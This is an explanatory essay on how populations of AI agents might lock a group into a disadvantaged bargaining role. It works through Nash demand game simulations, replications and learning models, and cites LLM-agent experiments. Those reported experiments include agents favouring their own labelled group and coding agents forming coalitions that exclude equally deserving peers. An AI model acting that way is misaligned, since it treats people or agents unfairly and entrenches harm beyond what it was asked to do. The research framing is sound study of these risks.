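# How populations of AI agents might lock humans or minorities into disadvantaged roles

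## The question and the bargaining game behind it

A population of AI agents is a set of programs, most of them now running on large language models, that interact repeatedly without a person directing each exchange. They write software alongside each other, negotiate prices and choose whom to work with. Economists and philosophers have long studied a risk in such repeated interactions, mostly in human societies. If the parties can see a label on each other, the label can come to determine who gets more, even if it meant nothing at the start. The arrangement can then last because nobody gains by being the first to abandon it. If this happens among AI agents, the losing side might be a minority of the agents or the people who have to deal with them.

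In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight language-model agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between two peers, one from each group. Every split went into the logs of the agents involved, along with the group names, so by the end each agent had about thirty past dealings to consult. Chen then asked for one more division, with the option of keeping points. The group names alone shifted only about 2 of the ten points towards an agent's own group. The log added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models in the study. A few recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, split almost evenly throughout.

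Agents also bargain over the resources they need for their work. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) let five coding agents negotiate for time on a single shared machine. Each agent had its own programming job and a private deadline. Agents running on the model GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of negotiation rounds when they could remember earlier rounds, and in none when they could not. With some models, a few of the coalitions shut out other agents whose requests were just as good. The agents had no group names, so they formed alliances as individuals.

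Blue and Gold are tags, visible labels that at the start carry no information about an agent's ability or behaviour. Real systems can have tags that nobody planned, such as the name of each agent's model family. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of nine to twenty-five agents from several families elect a leader or vote on whom to remove. When the agents could see family names, agreement clustered by name. Agreement still clustered by label when the researchers replaced the names with colours. It also followed the names after the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the models, so differences between the models cannot explain that clustering.

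A convention is a way of handling a recurring situation that each party follows because the others do, and that could have been different. Sharecropping, itself a division problem, is an example. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026), which proposes a way to detect norms among AI systems, cites survey data from more than 300 Indian villages. Nearly everyone within a village split the harvest on the same terms, yet the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. In the bargaining models below, a norm is a convention that has become self-sustaining. Everyone's experience makes the customary demand the best one to make, and making it gives everyone else the same experience.

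A disadvantage is locked in when it persists because no single agent gains by departing from it, even though another stable arrangement exists. Requiring a second stable arrangement excludes many cases. For example, Anagnou and Salge describe high-frequency trading firms racing to cut the signal time between Chicago and New York, first with a dedicated cable and soon afterwards with microwave links. No firm gains by slowing down alone, but this is not lock-in, because a slower market would not be stable. The first firm to speed up would undo it.

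### Training data and ability as rival explanations

Agents can end up unequal for reasons that have nothing to do with lock-in, and the remedies differ.

One is bias that a model picked up from its training text. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 language models sentence openings such as "We are" and found that the models favoured their own group and disparaged others, much as humans do. Tech Policy Press, in *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, described experiments in which fine-tuning the older model GPT-2 on fully partisan text increased this bias. Fine-tuning it on text without sentences that praised the in-group or attacked the out-group brought the bias down to the original model's level or lower.

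Bargaining itself can produce inequality, so cleaner data would not be enough to prevent lock-in. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) gives conditions under which a learning algorithm converges to an unequal outcome by playing a repeated bargaining game, with no skew in any training set. In its simplified game, one player always proposes first, so the players differ in role but not in merit. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor makes the corresponding point about people in an interview, UCI's *The Origins of Unfairness* (2021). Unfair conventions emerge easily in her models without gender or racial bias, though she adds that such biases matter in real societies. Bias and bargaining can also combine, since a slight inherited bias might tip a population towards one convention, which would then persist without the bias.

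Differences in ability are the other rival explanation for unequal outcomes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. In two of four parallel markets, each employee's agent was randomly assigned to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. The employees did not notice the gap, and rated the fairness of both agents' deals almost identically. Someone with the weaker agent could presumably close this gap alone by getting the stronger one, but that would not help a person disadvantaged by a locked-in convention, because the better agent would still meet partners who expect it to accept less.

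### The Nash demand game

The standard model of dividing a resource goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Two players each demand a share. If the demands total no more than the resource, both players get what they asked for. If not, both get the disagreement payoff, which is zero in the basic model. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) limit the players to three possible demands on a resource of 100: Low (30), Medium (50) and High (70). In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

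| | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | **30, 70** |
| **Demand 50** | 50, 30 | **50, 50** | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 70** | **70, 30** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The cells in bold are the game's pure Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of definite demands from which neither player gains by changing alone. At (30, 70), if the player with 30 asks for 50 instead, the demands add up to 120 and that player gets nothing. The player with 70 can only ask for less and receive less. The same reasoning applies to (70, 30) with the players swapped. At (50, 50), a player who asks for more gets nothing, and one who asks for less gets 30.

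In every other cell, at least one player would gain by changing their demand. At (30, 30) and (30, 50), a player who asked for 30 could have asked for more and got it. At (50, 70), the player who asked for 50 gets nothing and would get 30 by asking for 30 instead. At (70, 70), both get nothing, and either would get 30 by making the same change. All three equilibria use up the whole resource, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer the equal one.

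Which equilibrium a population reaches depends on how its members choose their demands. Axtell and colleagues simulate a population in which agents are repeatedly paired at random. Each agent remembers the last few demands its opponents made, uses their frequencies to estimate what the next opponent will demand, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, called its best reply. Occasionally an agent picks a demand at random instead, which represents error or experimentation.

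Suppose an agent remembers ten opponents, of whom seven demanded Low, two Medium and one High. Its expected payoffs are:

- High succeeds only against Low: 0.7 × 70 = 49.
- Medium succeeds against Low and Medium: 0.9 × 50 = 45.
- Low always succeeds: 30.

So it demands 70. If one memory changes, so that the agent recalls six Low demands, three Medium and one High, the expected payoff from High drops to 42 while Medium stays at 45, and the agent asks for half. In general, High beats Medium only when remembered Low demands outnumber remembered Medium ones by more than five to two. Low becomes the best reply when more than 40% of remembered demands were High and fewer than three in seven were Low. An agent whose partners have often demanded High therefore tends to demand Low, and its next partner remembers that Low demand, which gives that partner more reason to demand High.

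These agents follow a few lines of code and stand in for people. Only experiments on agents built on language models can show whether those agents choose by anything like best reply.

### Why equal division usually wins without tags

Without tags, an agent can't tell which partners to demand more from and which to accept less from, so any demand that becomes general has to work when both agents make it. Only 50 does, because two agents who both demand 70 get nothing, and two who both demand 30 waste 40 of the 100. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, a survey of this literature, O'Connor (2022) attributes the pull of equal division to that efficiency, because agents who demand half never clash with one another or leave anything over, so they do better on average and others come to act as they do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the argument in the 1990s to explain where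 human norms of fairness come from.

*Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) measured how often a population settles on equal division in a game of dividing ten dimes. Each demand's share of the population grew if it earned more than the average and shrank if it earned less, a rule called the replicator dynamics. Of 100,000 runs, each started from a random mixture of demands, 62,209 ended with everyone demanding half. Another 27,469 settled into a mixture of agents who demanded four dimes and agents who demanded six, and 8,801 into a mixture of threes and sevens. Nearly all the rest mixed demands still further apart. Equal division was the most likely result, but more than a third of the runs did not reach it.

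Equal division becomes much more common if agents deal only with their neighbours. On a grid of 10,000 agents who copied their most successful neighbour, it took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about sixteen generations on average. Patches of equal dividers grow because agents at the edge copy the more successful equal dividers behind them. An agent one row inside the patch meets eight others like itself and collects forty dimes. An agent just outside that demands six gets nothing from the three equal dividers it faces and at most thirty dimes from its other five neighbours. When Alexander and Skyrms drew new neighbours at random each generation, the success rate fell back to about 70%.

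The economist Peyton Young showed that if agents occasionally err, chance will eventually move a population out of any state, but it takes far more errors to leave equal division than an unequal mixture. As errors become rare, the long-run share of time that the population spends at equal division approaches one. Young calls this property stochastic stability. Alexander and Skyrms doubt that it explains much, because the wait for equal division can be enormous and an explanation that "lives at infinity" is of little use for a population with a finite life.

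Axtell and colleagues use the term "equity norm" for the state in which everyone expects, demands and receives half. Mixtures of Low and High demands underlie what they call a fractious state, a lasting state without a settled norm in which agents often demand too much or too little. If Low is 30, High is 70 and a share *p* of the population demands Low, a High demand earns 70*p* on average and a Low demand earns 30. The two do equally well when *p* is 3/7, with about 43% demanding Low and 57% High. O'Connor describes the typical mixture as mostly Low, which is right for a 40/60 split but not for 30/70. The average payoff in the 30/70 mixture is 30, compared with 50 under the equity norm, and a newcomer who asks for half averages only about 21.

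Memory makes the trap harder to escape. In the model of Axtell and colleagues, Medium is never the best reply for an agent that remembers no Medium demands, so a population that has forgotten compromise has no reason to try it. In one run, the agents each got only about a quarter of the resource, half of what they would have received under the equity norm. Still, no disadvantaged class formed, because the same agent would demand High at one time and Low at another.

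Tags make an unequal outcome possible without waste, because two agents can use them to settle which one demands 70 and which accepts 30. A discriminatory norm is a self-sustaining state in which one tagged group regularly demands more from the other and gets it.

### What would count as lock-in among AI agents

A study shows lock-in only if the groups start in equal positions, a lasting gap develops between them, and no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

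To start out symmetric, the groups must have the same model, instructions and resources, and differ only in their tag. The tag also has to be neutral, and the names of real companies or peoples may not be, because models have been trained on text about them. Anagnou and Salge propose running a system many times under similar conditions to see whether it settles on different outcomes. If Blue comes out ahead in some runs and Gold in others, the outcome depended on what happened during each run, and more than one stable arrangement is possible. If Blue always wins, it had some advantage from the beginning.

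The gap has to be in what the groups receive, not just in how much each prefers its own members. *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) comes close to an ideal start, with ten agents labelled Kappa, ten labelled Tilon, and every trust score at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 500 turns, agents trusted their own group more than the other by 0.014 to 0.100, depending on the model, but only if they could see the labels. Lee did not test whether Kappa ended up better off than Tilon, and two groups of ten that favour themselves equally can end up with equal outcomes.

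To test whether an agent in the worse-off group would gain by departing from the norm, an experimenter can change that agent's demand, leave everyone else's alone, and compare its payoffs. Under a settled 70/30 norm, an agent that asks for 50 gets nothing instead of 30. Asking for 50 yields more on average than asking for 30 only after more than 60% of the other group has stopped demanding 70.

Chen's agents fail this part of the test. In the final decision, an agent lost every point it gave away and no one could retaliate later, so it would have gained by keeping all ten. On nearly every model, agents with a history kept fewer than three. Chen attributes their favouritism to conformity with the behaviour they had observed. Such favouritism may be just as durable in practice, but incentives do not sustain it, so a remedy that changes incentives might not end it.

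An early lead is even weaker evidence. Kumar and colleagues gave one of their five coding agents 1,500 credits to bid with and the others 1,000. An even rotation would put each agent first in the queue in 20% of rounds. With GLM-5.3, the agent that started with more credits won first place in 45% of rounds while it still had most of its budget, but in 11% once it had less than a third left. The advantage lasted with some other models, but the researchers had deliberately made the start unequal.

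## How a meaningless label becomes a class system

Axtell and colleagues add tags to the bargaining model by giving half the agents a dark tag and the other half a light one. The groups are otherwise identical. All agents have the same memory length, follow the same rule and err at the same rate, and no rule makes agents favour their own colour.

Agents still meet in random pairs, whatever their colours, and each bargains once per period on average. As before, they make the best reply to what they remember or, with a small probability ε, pick a demand at random. But each agent now remembers the tag as well as the demand of each of its last *m* opponents. When it meets a new opponent, it replies only to what past opponents with the same tag demanded. If it remembers nobody with that tag, it picks a demand at random.

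A dark agent therefore has one set of expectations about dark opponents and another about light ones. Bargaining can settle separately among dark agents, among light agents, and between the two groups. Agents of the same colour share the same tag, so bargaining among them can lead to the same outcomes as in the untagged model, either equal division or a fractious state. Between colours, a 70/30 split in favour of either side is also possible.

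### Four runs from different starting points

Axtell and colleagues report four runs with 100 agents, 50 of each colour, and a memory length of 20. Agents picked at random 20% of the time (ε = 0.2), but a random pick matches the best reply one time in three, so they erred about 13% of the time. The runs began from different random states and reached different outcomes.

| Period | Dark with dark | Light with light | Dark with light |
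|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Near equal division | Near equal division | Near equal division |
| 150 | Near equal division | Fractious | Near equal division |
| 225 | Near equal division | Near equal division | Dark demands 70, light 30 |
| 260 | Near equal division | Fractious | Dark demands 70, light 30 |

In the run shown at period 225, the paper reports that when agents of different colours meet, dark agents get 70 on average and light agents get 30. Those are the payoffs without errors, and at the error rate in these runs they would be nearer 58 and 27. About half of an agent's meetings are with its own colour, where everyone gets 50, so the averages over all meetings are roughly 60 and 40 before errors.

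Axtell and colleagues were most interested in the run shown at period 260, which they describe as a divided underclass under a unified elite. Light agents get 30 from dark agents and do no better among themselves, because a settled mixture of High and Low demands also averages about 30. Light agents therefore average half as much as dark agents overall, even though every agent makes its best reply except when it errs.

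In this model, what an agent remembers about its own colour doesn't affect what it demands from the other colour, so the light agents can't be losing to the dark ones because they are divided.

Axtell and colleagues varied the starting state across four runs to illustrate path dependence, meaning that early accidents decide where a population ends up. They did not count how many starts led to each outcome, so the runs show what can happen but not how often, and the frequency turns out to matter a good deal.

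### From a few High demands to a settled expectation

The 70/30 split develops through ordinary meetings between agents. The table shows one light agent and one dark agent, each of which remembers 20 opponents of the other colour. The histories are invented, but the payoffs follow from the rules.

| Memory of the other colour | Low earns | Medium earns | High earns | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
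| Light agent: 7 High, 7 Medium, 6 Low | 30 | 32.5 | 21 | Medium |
| Same agent, two meetings later: 9 High, 5 Medium, 6 Low | 30 | 27.5 | 21 | **Low** |
| Dark agent: 6 High, 6 Medium, 8 Low | 30 | 35 | 28 | Medium |
| Same agent, four meetings later: 4 High, 4 Medium, 12 Low | 30 | 40 | 42 | **High** |

The light agent begins by asking for half (Medium). Then two dark opponents demand High, perhaps by error, and those demands replace two Medium ones in its memory. Asking for half now fails too often, so it asks dark opponents for 30 (Low). Every dark agent it meets remembers that Low demand. The dark agent in the table also begins by asking for half. After four more Low demands from light opponents, High earns slightly more than Medium, so it switches to High. Its High demands then give other light agents a reason to switch to Low.

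If this goes on long enough, light agents remember only High demands from dark ones, and dark agents remember only Low demands from light ones. Each group's expectations are then accurate, but only because the other group acts on the matching expectations.

Often the process stops early. A single light agent that switches to Low hardly changes the experience of dark agents, because they meet fifty different light agents. Medium demands also reinforce themselves, since an agent that remembers mostly Medium demands will demand Medium too. To outweigh this, a run of High demands has to reach enough light agents at about the same time.

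### The part played by chance

No rule in the model favours dark over light agents, so with equal groups and unbiased starts, a 70/30 split is equally likely to favour either group. The tag makes an unequal split workable, and chance, through the agents' early memories and random demands, determines which group benefits. O'Connor (2025) calls tags a "symmetry breaker" in the lecture slides *Dynamics of Inequity*, but a tag alone does not produce inequality. If all the agents began with only Medium demands in memory and never erred, they would divide equally forever, whatever their colours.

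In a different model, which has no such accidents, agents that start equal can stay equal. In Mercy and Neil (2025), *The biased interaction game*, each agent holds an amount of value that stands for wealth or power. Two agents put part of their value into a pot and split it according to how much each already holds and how scarce resources are. All 50 agents in one run began with exactly equal value and were still equal after 2,000 rounds (a Gini coefficient of 0.00). When agents began with random, unequal amounts at the same level of scarcity, they separated into richer and poorer bands.

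Equal agents stay equal in this game because two of them choose the same mix of strategies and each gets back what it put in. Random pairing makes no difference when every possible partner is the same. In the model of Axtell and colleagues, by contrast, agents with identical abilities have different experiences and act on them.

Copies of one language model would probably be more like Axtell and colleagues' agents. They start out the same, but developers usually let models choose their words with some randomness, and the copies deal with different partners, so their logs would soon differ. It is unclear whether those differences would grow into a norm.

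### How often the unequal norm appears

Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011) rebuilt the simulation in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*. In runs without tags, they found the same two regimes, equal division and the fractious state. As in the original, getting from the fractious state to equal division took longer with longer memories and larger populations.

The results with tags gave the original paper less support. Using 100 agents and a memory of 20, Poza and colleagues never saw an unequal norm, and they contacted Axtell to check that they had the right decision rule. Unequal outcomes did appear when they cut the population to 20 agents, ten of each colour, with a memory of 5 and ε at 0.05. Some of these runs ended with one colour demanding High and the other Low. In some, one colour divided equally within itself while the other was fractious. Poza and colleagues still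 describe the chance of any outcome other than equal division as very low. They conclude that their results agree with the original, but the agreement is only about which outcomes are possible, not how easily they arise.

The payoffs suggest why. Suppose an agent's memory contains equal numbers of Low, Medium and High demands, as it would on average if chance filled it. Demanding Medium then earns an average of 33.3, compared with 30 for Low and 23.3 for High, so equal division has an initial advantage. With long memories and fifty agents on each side, chance variations mostly average out and this advantage determines the outcome. With five memories and ten agents on each side, they average out less, so chance has more influence on the outcome.

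The starting states may also have differed. All three demands earn the same when a memory contains about 43% Low, 17% Medium and 40% High. Axtell and colleagues started one of their untagged runs near this balance point, where small chance events can decide which outcome a population reaches. They describe the starts of their tagged runs only as random. If those runs also started near the balance point, that would explain why they found unequal norms where Poza and colleagues did not.

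Unequal norms appeared much more often when Poza and colleagues made a small change to the decision rule. Their agents replied only to the most frequent demand in memory, ignoring how often the others occurred. An agent that remembers 8 Low demands, 7 Medium and 5 High treats its next opponent as certain to demand Low, so it demands High. Under the original rule it would demand Medium, which earns 37.5 on average against 28 for High. The new rule removes equal division's initial advantage, because each demand is equally likely to be the most frequent in a random memory. Poza and colleagues also easily reproduced every kind of division that Axtell and colleagues had reported.

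This matters for agents that summarise their past dealings instead of counting them. An agent that notes "Gold agents usually give way" has discarded the exceptions, much as the most-frequent-demand rule does. Short summaries could therefore make unequal norms more likely than full logs would, though Poza and colleagues did not study language models.

Poza and colleagues also let memories start empty and grow by one entry per meeting, which is closer to how a newly deployed agent starts. After one meeting, an agent demands High if its partner demanded Low, Low if its partner demanded High, and half only if its partner demanded Medium. Most agents therefore start at the extremes, and the population took longer to reach equal division. They ran this test without tags, so it doesn't show whether empty memories make an unequal norm between groups more likely.

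They also varied the Low demand between 5 and 45, with High making up the rest of the 100, and measured how long an untagged population took to leave the fractious state. The payoffs clearly affected the wait, but the paper contradicts itself on the direction. Its analysis links longer waits to a bigger difference between the three demands, and so to a smaller Low payoff, but its conclusion links them to a larger Low payoff. Poza, Villafáñez and Pajares, in *Impact of tag recognition in economic decisions*, agree with the conclusion. They explain that Low is a guaranteed payment, so raising it gives agents less reason to try anything else.

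### Learning by copying and learning by reward

Unequal norms can arise even when agents do not learn by choosing the best reply to a memory. In the version that O'Connor describes, agents copy successful members of their own group. Each agent's strategy has two parts, one for each kind of partner. For example, a green agent might demand Medium from other greens and Low from yellows. Because agents copy only within their own group, each group's behaviour towards the other changes separately.

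Copying can produce a class system. Suppose greens and yellows divide a resource of 10 by demanding 3 (Low), 5 (Medium) or 7 (High). Among greens facing yellows, 60% demand Low, 20% Medium and 20% High. Among yellows facing greens, 50% demand High, 30% Medium and 20% Low. A yellow then earns an average of 4.2 from High, 4 from Medium and 3 from Low, while a green earns 3 from Low, 2.5 from Medium and 1.4 from High. If each demand's share changes in proportion to what it earns relative to the group's average, one round of copying raises High from 50% to 54% among yellows and Low from 60% to 70% among greens. Each change increases the other's advantage over the alternative demands in the next round, even if agents remember none of their opponents.

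This process has three stable results between groups: equal division, High for yellows and Low for greens, or the reverse. O'Connor argues that once groups exist, inequity is the more likely outcome, and that it requires only that agents recognise categories, condition their behaviour on them, and learn to do what benefits themselves. O'Connor also cites the work of Poza and colleagues as confirming the general picture. That work does confirm that unequal norms are possible, but its results at the original settings are evidence that they are uncommon.

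The physicist Gérard Weisbuch makes a stronger objection. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, replaced the memory of opponents' demands with learning from reward. An agent has a preference *J* for each demand. After each meeting all three preferences shrink by a fraction γ, and the agent adds its payoff to the preference for the demand it made:

*J* ← (1 − γ)*J* + payoff

The agent then chooses each demand with probability proportional to exp(β*J*), so when β is large, it nearly always makes the demand it prefers most. With γ at 0.05, an agent that always demands half and always gets it ends up with a preference of 0.5/0.05 = 10 for that demand.

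Weisbuch ran this with two groups of 100 agents. One group always began with roughly neutral preferences, while the other's starting preferences varied from run to run. The system had an equilibrium in which everyone in one group demanded High and everyone in the other demanded Low. The population reached it only when the group that ended up demanding High had started with a stronger preference for High, and never from unbiased random starts. Weisbuch concludes that this kind of learning reinforces and preserves discrimination but does not create it, and suggests that wars and invasions supplied the initial bias in human history.

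This disagreement probably comes partly from how the models randomize their starting conditions. In models of copying, researchers usually draw each group's initial mix of demands at random, so one group often begins with many more High demanders than the other. Weisbuch drew each agent's preferences at random around the same neutral point, so individual differences averaged out within each group, leaving a much smaller difference between groups for learning to amplify. For language-model agents, an initial difference between groups could come from training data, a small population, or the first few deals in a log. The last two could produce one even if the designer has ruled out deliberate bias.

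Oliveira (2023), in *The emergence of social inequality*, placed 120 agents in a ring, each with a starting wealth of 1. Each agent bargained with each of its two neighbours over a ten-slice pie and had to make the same demand of both. The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard machine-learning algorithm in which each agent estimates what every possible demand earns and updates its estimates after each round. They often chose demands at random early on, but rarely did so later. After 1,000 rounds of practice, the size of each pie began to depend on the wealth of the two agents sharing it. After 3,000 rounds, the agents wasted only about 2% of the resources, but their final wealth mostly ranged from 0.4 to 1.5.

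So learning agents with equal wealth and equivalent positions can become unequal. However, Oliveira's agents had no tags, and the inequality was between individuals, not groups. Fixed neighbours may have had some of the same effect as tags, since an agent whose neighbour always demands seven slices can learn to ask for three.

Oliveira also gave agents different starting wealth according to their class. In a society of four classes, the classes ended up with nearly the same wealth, but with six or twelve classes, agents who started richer finished richer on average. Oliveira then let agents in the twelve-class society move up or down according to their wealth. The hierarchy remained, with the average wealth at each level barely changed.

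### When the two roles have to differ

In the bargaining game, two agents can always divide equally. Some problems have no such solution because the agents must do different things. In the hawk-dove game, a hawk fights for a resource and a dove gives way. Two hawks hurt each other, and although two doves do well enough, either would do better by switching to hawk. A pair is stable only when one plays hawk and the other plays dove, and the hawk gets more. O'Connor cites models in which tags determine who plays which role, so that one group always plays dove when it meets the other.

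Division of labour has a similar structure. In a review of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*, the philosophers Aja Watkins and Rory Smead work through a game in which two agents succeed only if one does job A and the other does job B, which pays three times as much.

| | Other does A | Other does B |
|---|---|---|
| **Do A** | 0, 0 | **1, 3** |
| **Do B** | **3, 1** | 0, 0 |

Without tags, the population settles at one quarter A and three quarters B. Both jobs then earn 0.75 on average, and most meetings fail because both agents choose the same job. Now suppose the population is half men and half women, and a strategy appears in which the man does A and the woman does B whenever a man meets a woman. It spreads quickly because every mixed meeting now succeeds. Agents still average 0.75 in same-sex meetings. Averaged over all meetings, men earn about 0.88 and women 1.88.

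The group with the worse job therefore earns less than half as much as the other, but still more than it did without tags. That gain does not depend on job B paying exactly three times as much. If B pays *x*, an agent earns *x*/(1 + *x*) without tags, which is always less than the 1 that job A pays in a successful meeting. A man who insists on doing B when he meets a woman earns nothing from that meeting.

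In the division-of-labour game, the tag is useful to everyone, including the group it puts at a disadvantage. Hiding the tags would make both groups poorer unless agents found some other way to coordinate. Reversing the roles would be just as stable, but it would only move the disadvantage to the other group. In the bargaining game, by contrast, agents could ignore tags and still get 50 each, so the lower group would gain if the whole population moved to equal division.

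Taking turns is the obvious fair alternative. According to a review of O'Connor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this works when agents repeat the game, but less well when they gain by specialising. People take years to learn a trade, but copies of one language model can presumably swap jobs more easily, unless each has built up its own notes on the job it has been doing.

A tag with more than two values can produce a hierarchy with several levels. Watkins and Smead add eye colours to the game, with equal numbers of red, green and blue. In one arrangement, red-eyed agents get the better job when paired with either other colour, green-eyed agents get it with blue but not red, and blue-eyed agents get it with neither red nor green. Average earnings are about 2.25 for red, 1.58 for green and 0.92 for blue. All three are still above the 0.75 that everyone earns without tags.

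Watkins and Smead use this case against O'Connor's suggestion that gender exists to divide labour. Three equal groups coordinate better than two, because a random partner belongs to a different group two-thirds of the time instead of half. When strategies based on gender competed with strategies based on eye colour in 1,000 simulations, eye colour won 61.1% of the time. Height is more efficient still, since no two agents in the model are equally tall and the shorter one can always take the better job. But when Watkins and Smead added height to the competition, it won only 25.3% of runs, against 45% for eye colour and 29.6% for gender. The outcome depended on how many agents happened to be using each label at the start, as well as on how efficient the label was.

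## Why an unequal norm lasts

Once a 70/30 norm is established between dark and light agents, no agent gains by breaking it alone. In the model of Axtell and colleagues, only random demands can end it. Agents remember their opponents' demands, and enough random ones in an agent's memory change its best reply. How long the norm lasts depends on how many random demands this takes and how often that many occur close together.

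### How much contrary experience changes a demand

An agent that has always split equally with the other colour remembers only Medium demands. Suppose some of its opponents then start to demand High, until High demands make up a share *h* of its memory. Asking for half now earns 50(1 − *h*) on average, while asking for 30 always earns 30. The average from asking for half falls below 30 when *h* exceeds 40%, so the agent then switches to asking for 30.

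A dark agent that has always taken 70 from light agents remembers only Low demands from them. If a share *q* of the opponents it remembers had demanded Medium (50) instead, demanding 70 would earn an average of 70(1 − *q*), while demanding 50 would always earn 50. These are equal when *q* is 2/7, so the dark agent switches to demanding 50 once more than about 29% of the opponents it remembers demanded Medium.

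Both agents give up 20 points to avoid the risk of getting nothing. The agent with the larger share backs down sooner because 20 points is only two-sevenths of its 70, compared with two-fifths of the other agent's 50.

Other odd demands can also change a best reply, but more of them have to occur:

| What the agent is used to | Odd demands | New best reply | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (equal division) | High | Low | **more than 2/5** |
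| Medium (equal division) | Low | High | more than 5/7 |
| Low (upper side of 70/30) | Medium | Medium | **more than 2/7** |
| Low (upper side of 70/30) | High | Low | more than 4/7 |
| High (lower side of 70/30) | Low | High | more than 3/7 |
| High (lower side of 70/30) | Medium | Medium | more than 3/5 |

Mixing two kinds of odd demand does not lower the figures in bold. The 70/30 norm is therefore most vulnerable to light agents who ask for half. If enough of them do so by accident, a dark agent starts asking for half as well. Light agents who meet that agent often enough will then remember mostly demands for half and switch too. After that, the change can spread without further errors if the right agents happen to meet.

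### Why equal division wins in the very long run

To find which convention is stochastically stable, Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, compares how many mistakes it takes to leave each one.

Suppose agents remember 13 opponents of the other colour. A dark agent used to opponents who demand Low will lower its own demand after four of them demand Medium. An agent used to equal division will lower its demand after six opponents demand High. With ε at 0.1, an agent makes any particular wrong demand about one time in thirty, so the chance of four such errors in a row is 1 in 810,000, and the chance of six is 1 in 729 million. The run of errors that threatens equal division is therefore 900 times rarer than the one that threatens the 70/30 norm. If errors become ten times less common, that ratio rises to 90,000.

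As errors become rarer still, this ratio grows without limit, so equal division is stochastically stable. Axtell and colleagues report that in their tagged model, the only stochastically stable state has equal division both within and between the colours if memories are long and the population is large compared with the memory length.

However, making errors ten times less common also makes the run of four errors 10,000 times rarer, so the conditions that make equal division almost certain in the end also delay it.

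### How long the wait can be

Axtell and colleagues measured how long agents take to move from the fractious state to Medium demands in the version without tags. They started ten agents in the fractious state, with ε at 0.1, and ran the model until Medium demands made up at least 90% of every agent's memory. With a memory of 13, this took more than 100,000 periods on average (each agent bargains about once per period). With a memory of 18, it took about a million. The time grew exponentially with both memory length and the number of agents. They report that one fractious state in a population of 100 lasted more than a billion periods.

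Axtell and colleagues could not produce such figures for the class state, in which dark agents dominate and light agents are fractious among themselves. They tried settings that should have made change easy, with ten agents of each colour, a memory of 10 and ε at 0.1, but exits were too rare to study. In untagged populations, about a thousand periods had sometimes been enough for a change. They conclude that the class state is much harder to leave than the fractious one, and they call its expected duration an open problem.

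The comparison is hard to interpret because moving from this class state to equality takes two changes. The population must abandon the 70/30 norm, and the light agents must learn to compromise with each other. Either change could account for the long wait. Poza and colleagues rarely saw a class state form, but that is compatible with a long wait, because a state can be both hard to enter and hard to leave.

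Physicists call this kind of confinement broken ergodicity. A system is ergodic if, given enough time, it passes through all its possible states, wherever it started. *Broken ergodicity* (Palmer, 1982) describes physical systems that stay within one region of those states on any timescale that matters. Axtell and colleagues apply the idea to societies. If a population has a one-in-a-million chance per period of leaving a state, its chance of leaving within *T* periods is roughly *T* divided by a million. They suggest calling ergodicity broken when that chance is below some small level, such as one in a thousand. By that standard, a population that lasts fewer than 1,000 periods is effectively stuck, even though errors could in principle take it anywhere.

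More frequent errors can greatly shorten the wait. In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Kreindler and Young (2011) studied a population choosing between an established option and a better one, where agents gain by matching each other. They found that above a critical level of randomness, the expected wait stays bounded however large the population is. Below that level, it grows exponentially with the population. When about 5% of choices departed from the established option at the start, most agents had adopted the better one after some 20 to 50 opportunities each to revise their choice. These short waits may not apply to a 70/30 norm, because one side would lose from the change, whereas everyone gains in the game they studied.

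*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) finds that human norms, as such models suggest, stay stable for long periods and then change suddenly. Foot binding persisted in China for centuries, then almost disappeared within a generation. A norm can also outlast the incentives behind it. In the early 1960s, the United States changed its pension rules so that retiring at 62 was worth about as much as retiring at 65, yet retirements still peaked at 65 well into the 1990s.

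### When the losing side departs on purpose

People who refuse the worse share often do so deliberately. Bowles and Naidu (2008) build a model around such refusals in *Persistent Institutions*, with South African apartheid as their main example. White employers offered black workers low-paid menial jobs, and black workers did not demand skilled ones, because each side expected the other to keep to these terms. After a wave of strikes and protests that began in the 1970s, many employers raised wages and promoted black workers. Bowles and Naidu argue that these changes helped cause the political settlement of the 1990s.

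Their model uses a contract game, in which both sides get nothing unless they propose the same terms. In the Nash demand game, a player who asks for 50 still gets it when the other asks for 30. With the same 70/30 and 50/50 splits, the group that can most easily start a transition differs between the two games. The table shows what share of one group must depart from the norm before the other group's best reply changes, assuming that agents respond to everyone in the other group.

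| Change | Who departs | Demand game | Contract game |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 70/30 to equal | Lower group, which gains | 2/7 (29%) | 7/12 (58%) |
| From 70/30 to equal | Upper group, which loses | 3/5 (60%) | 3/8 (38%) |
| From equal to 70/30 | Future upper group, which gains | 2/5 (40%) | 5/8 (63%) |
| From equal to 70/30 | Future lower group, which loses | 5/7 (71%) | 5/12 (42%) |

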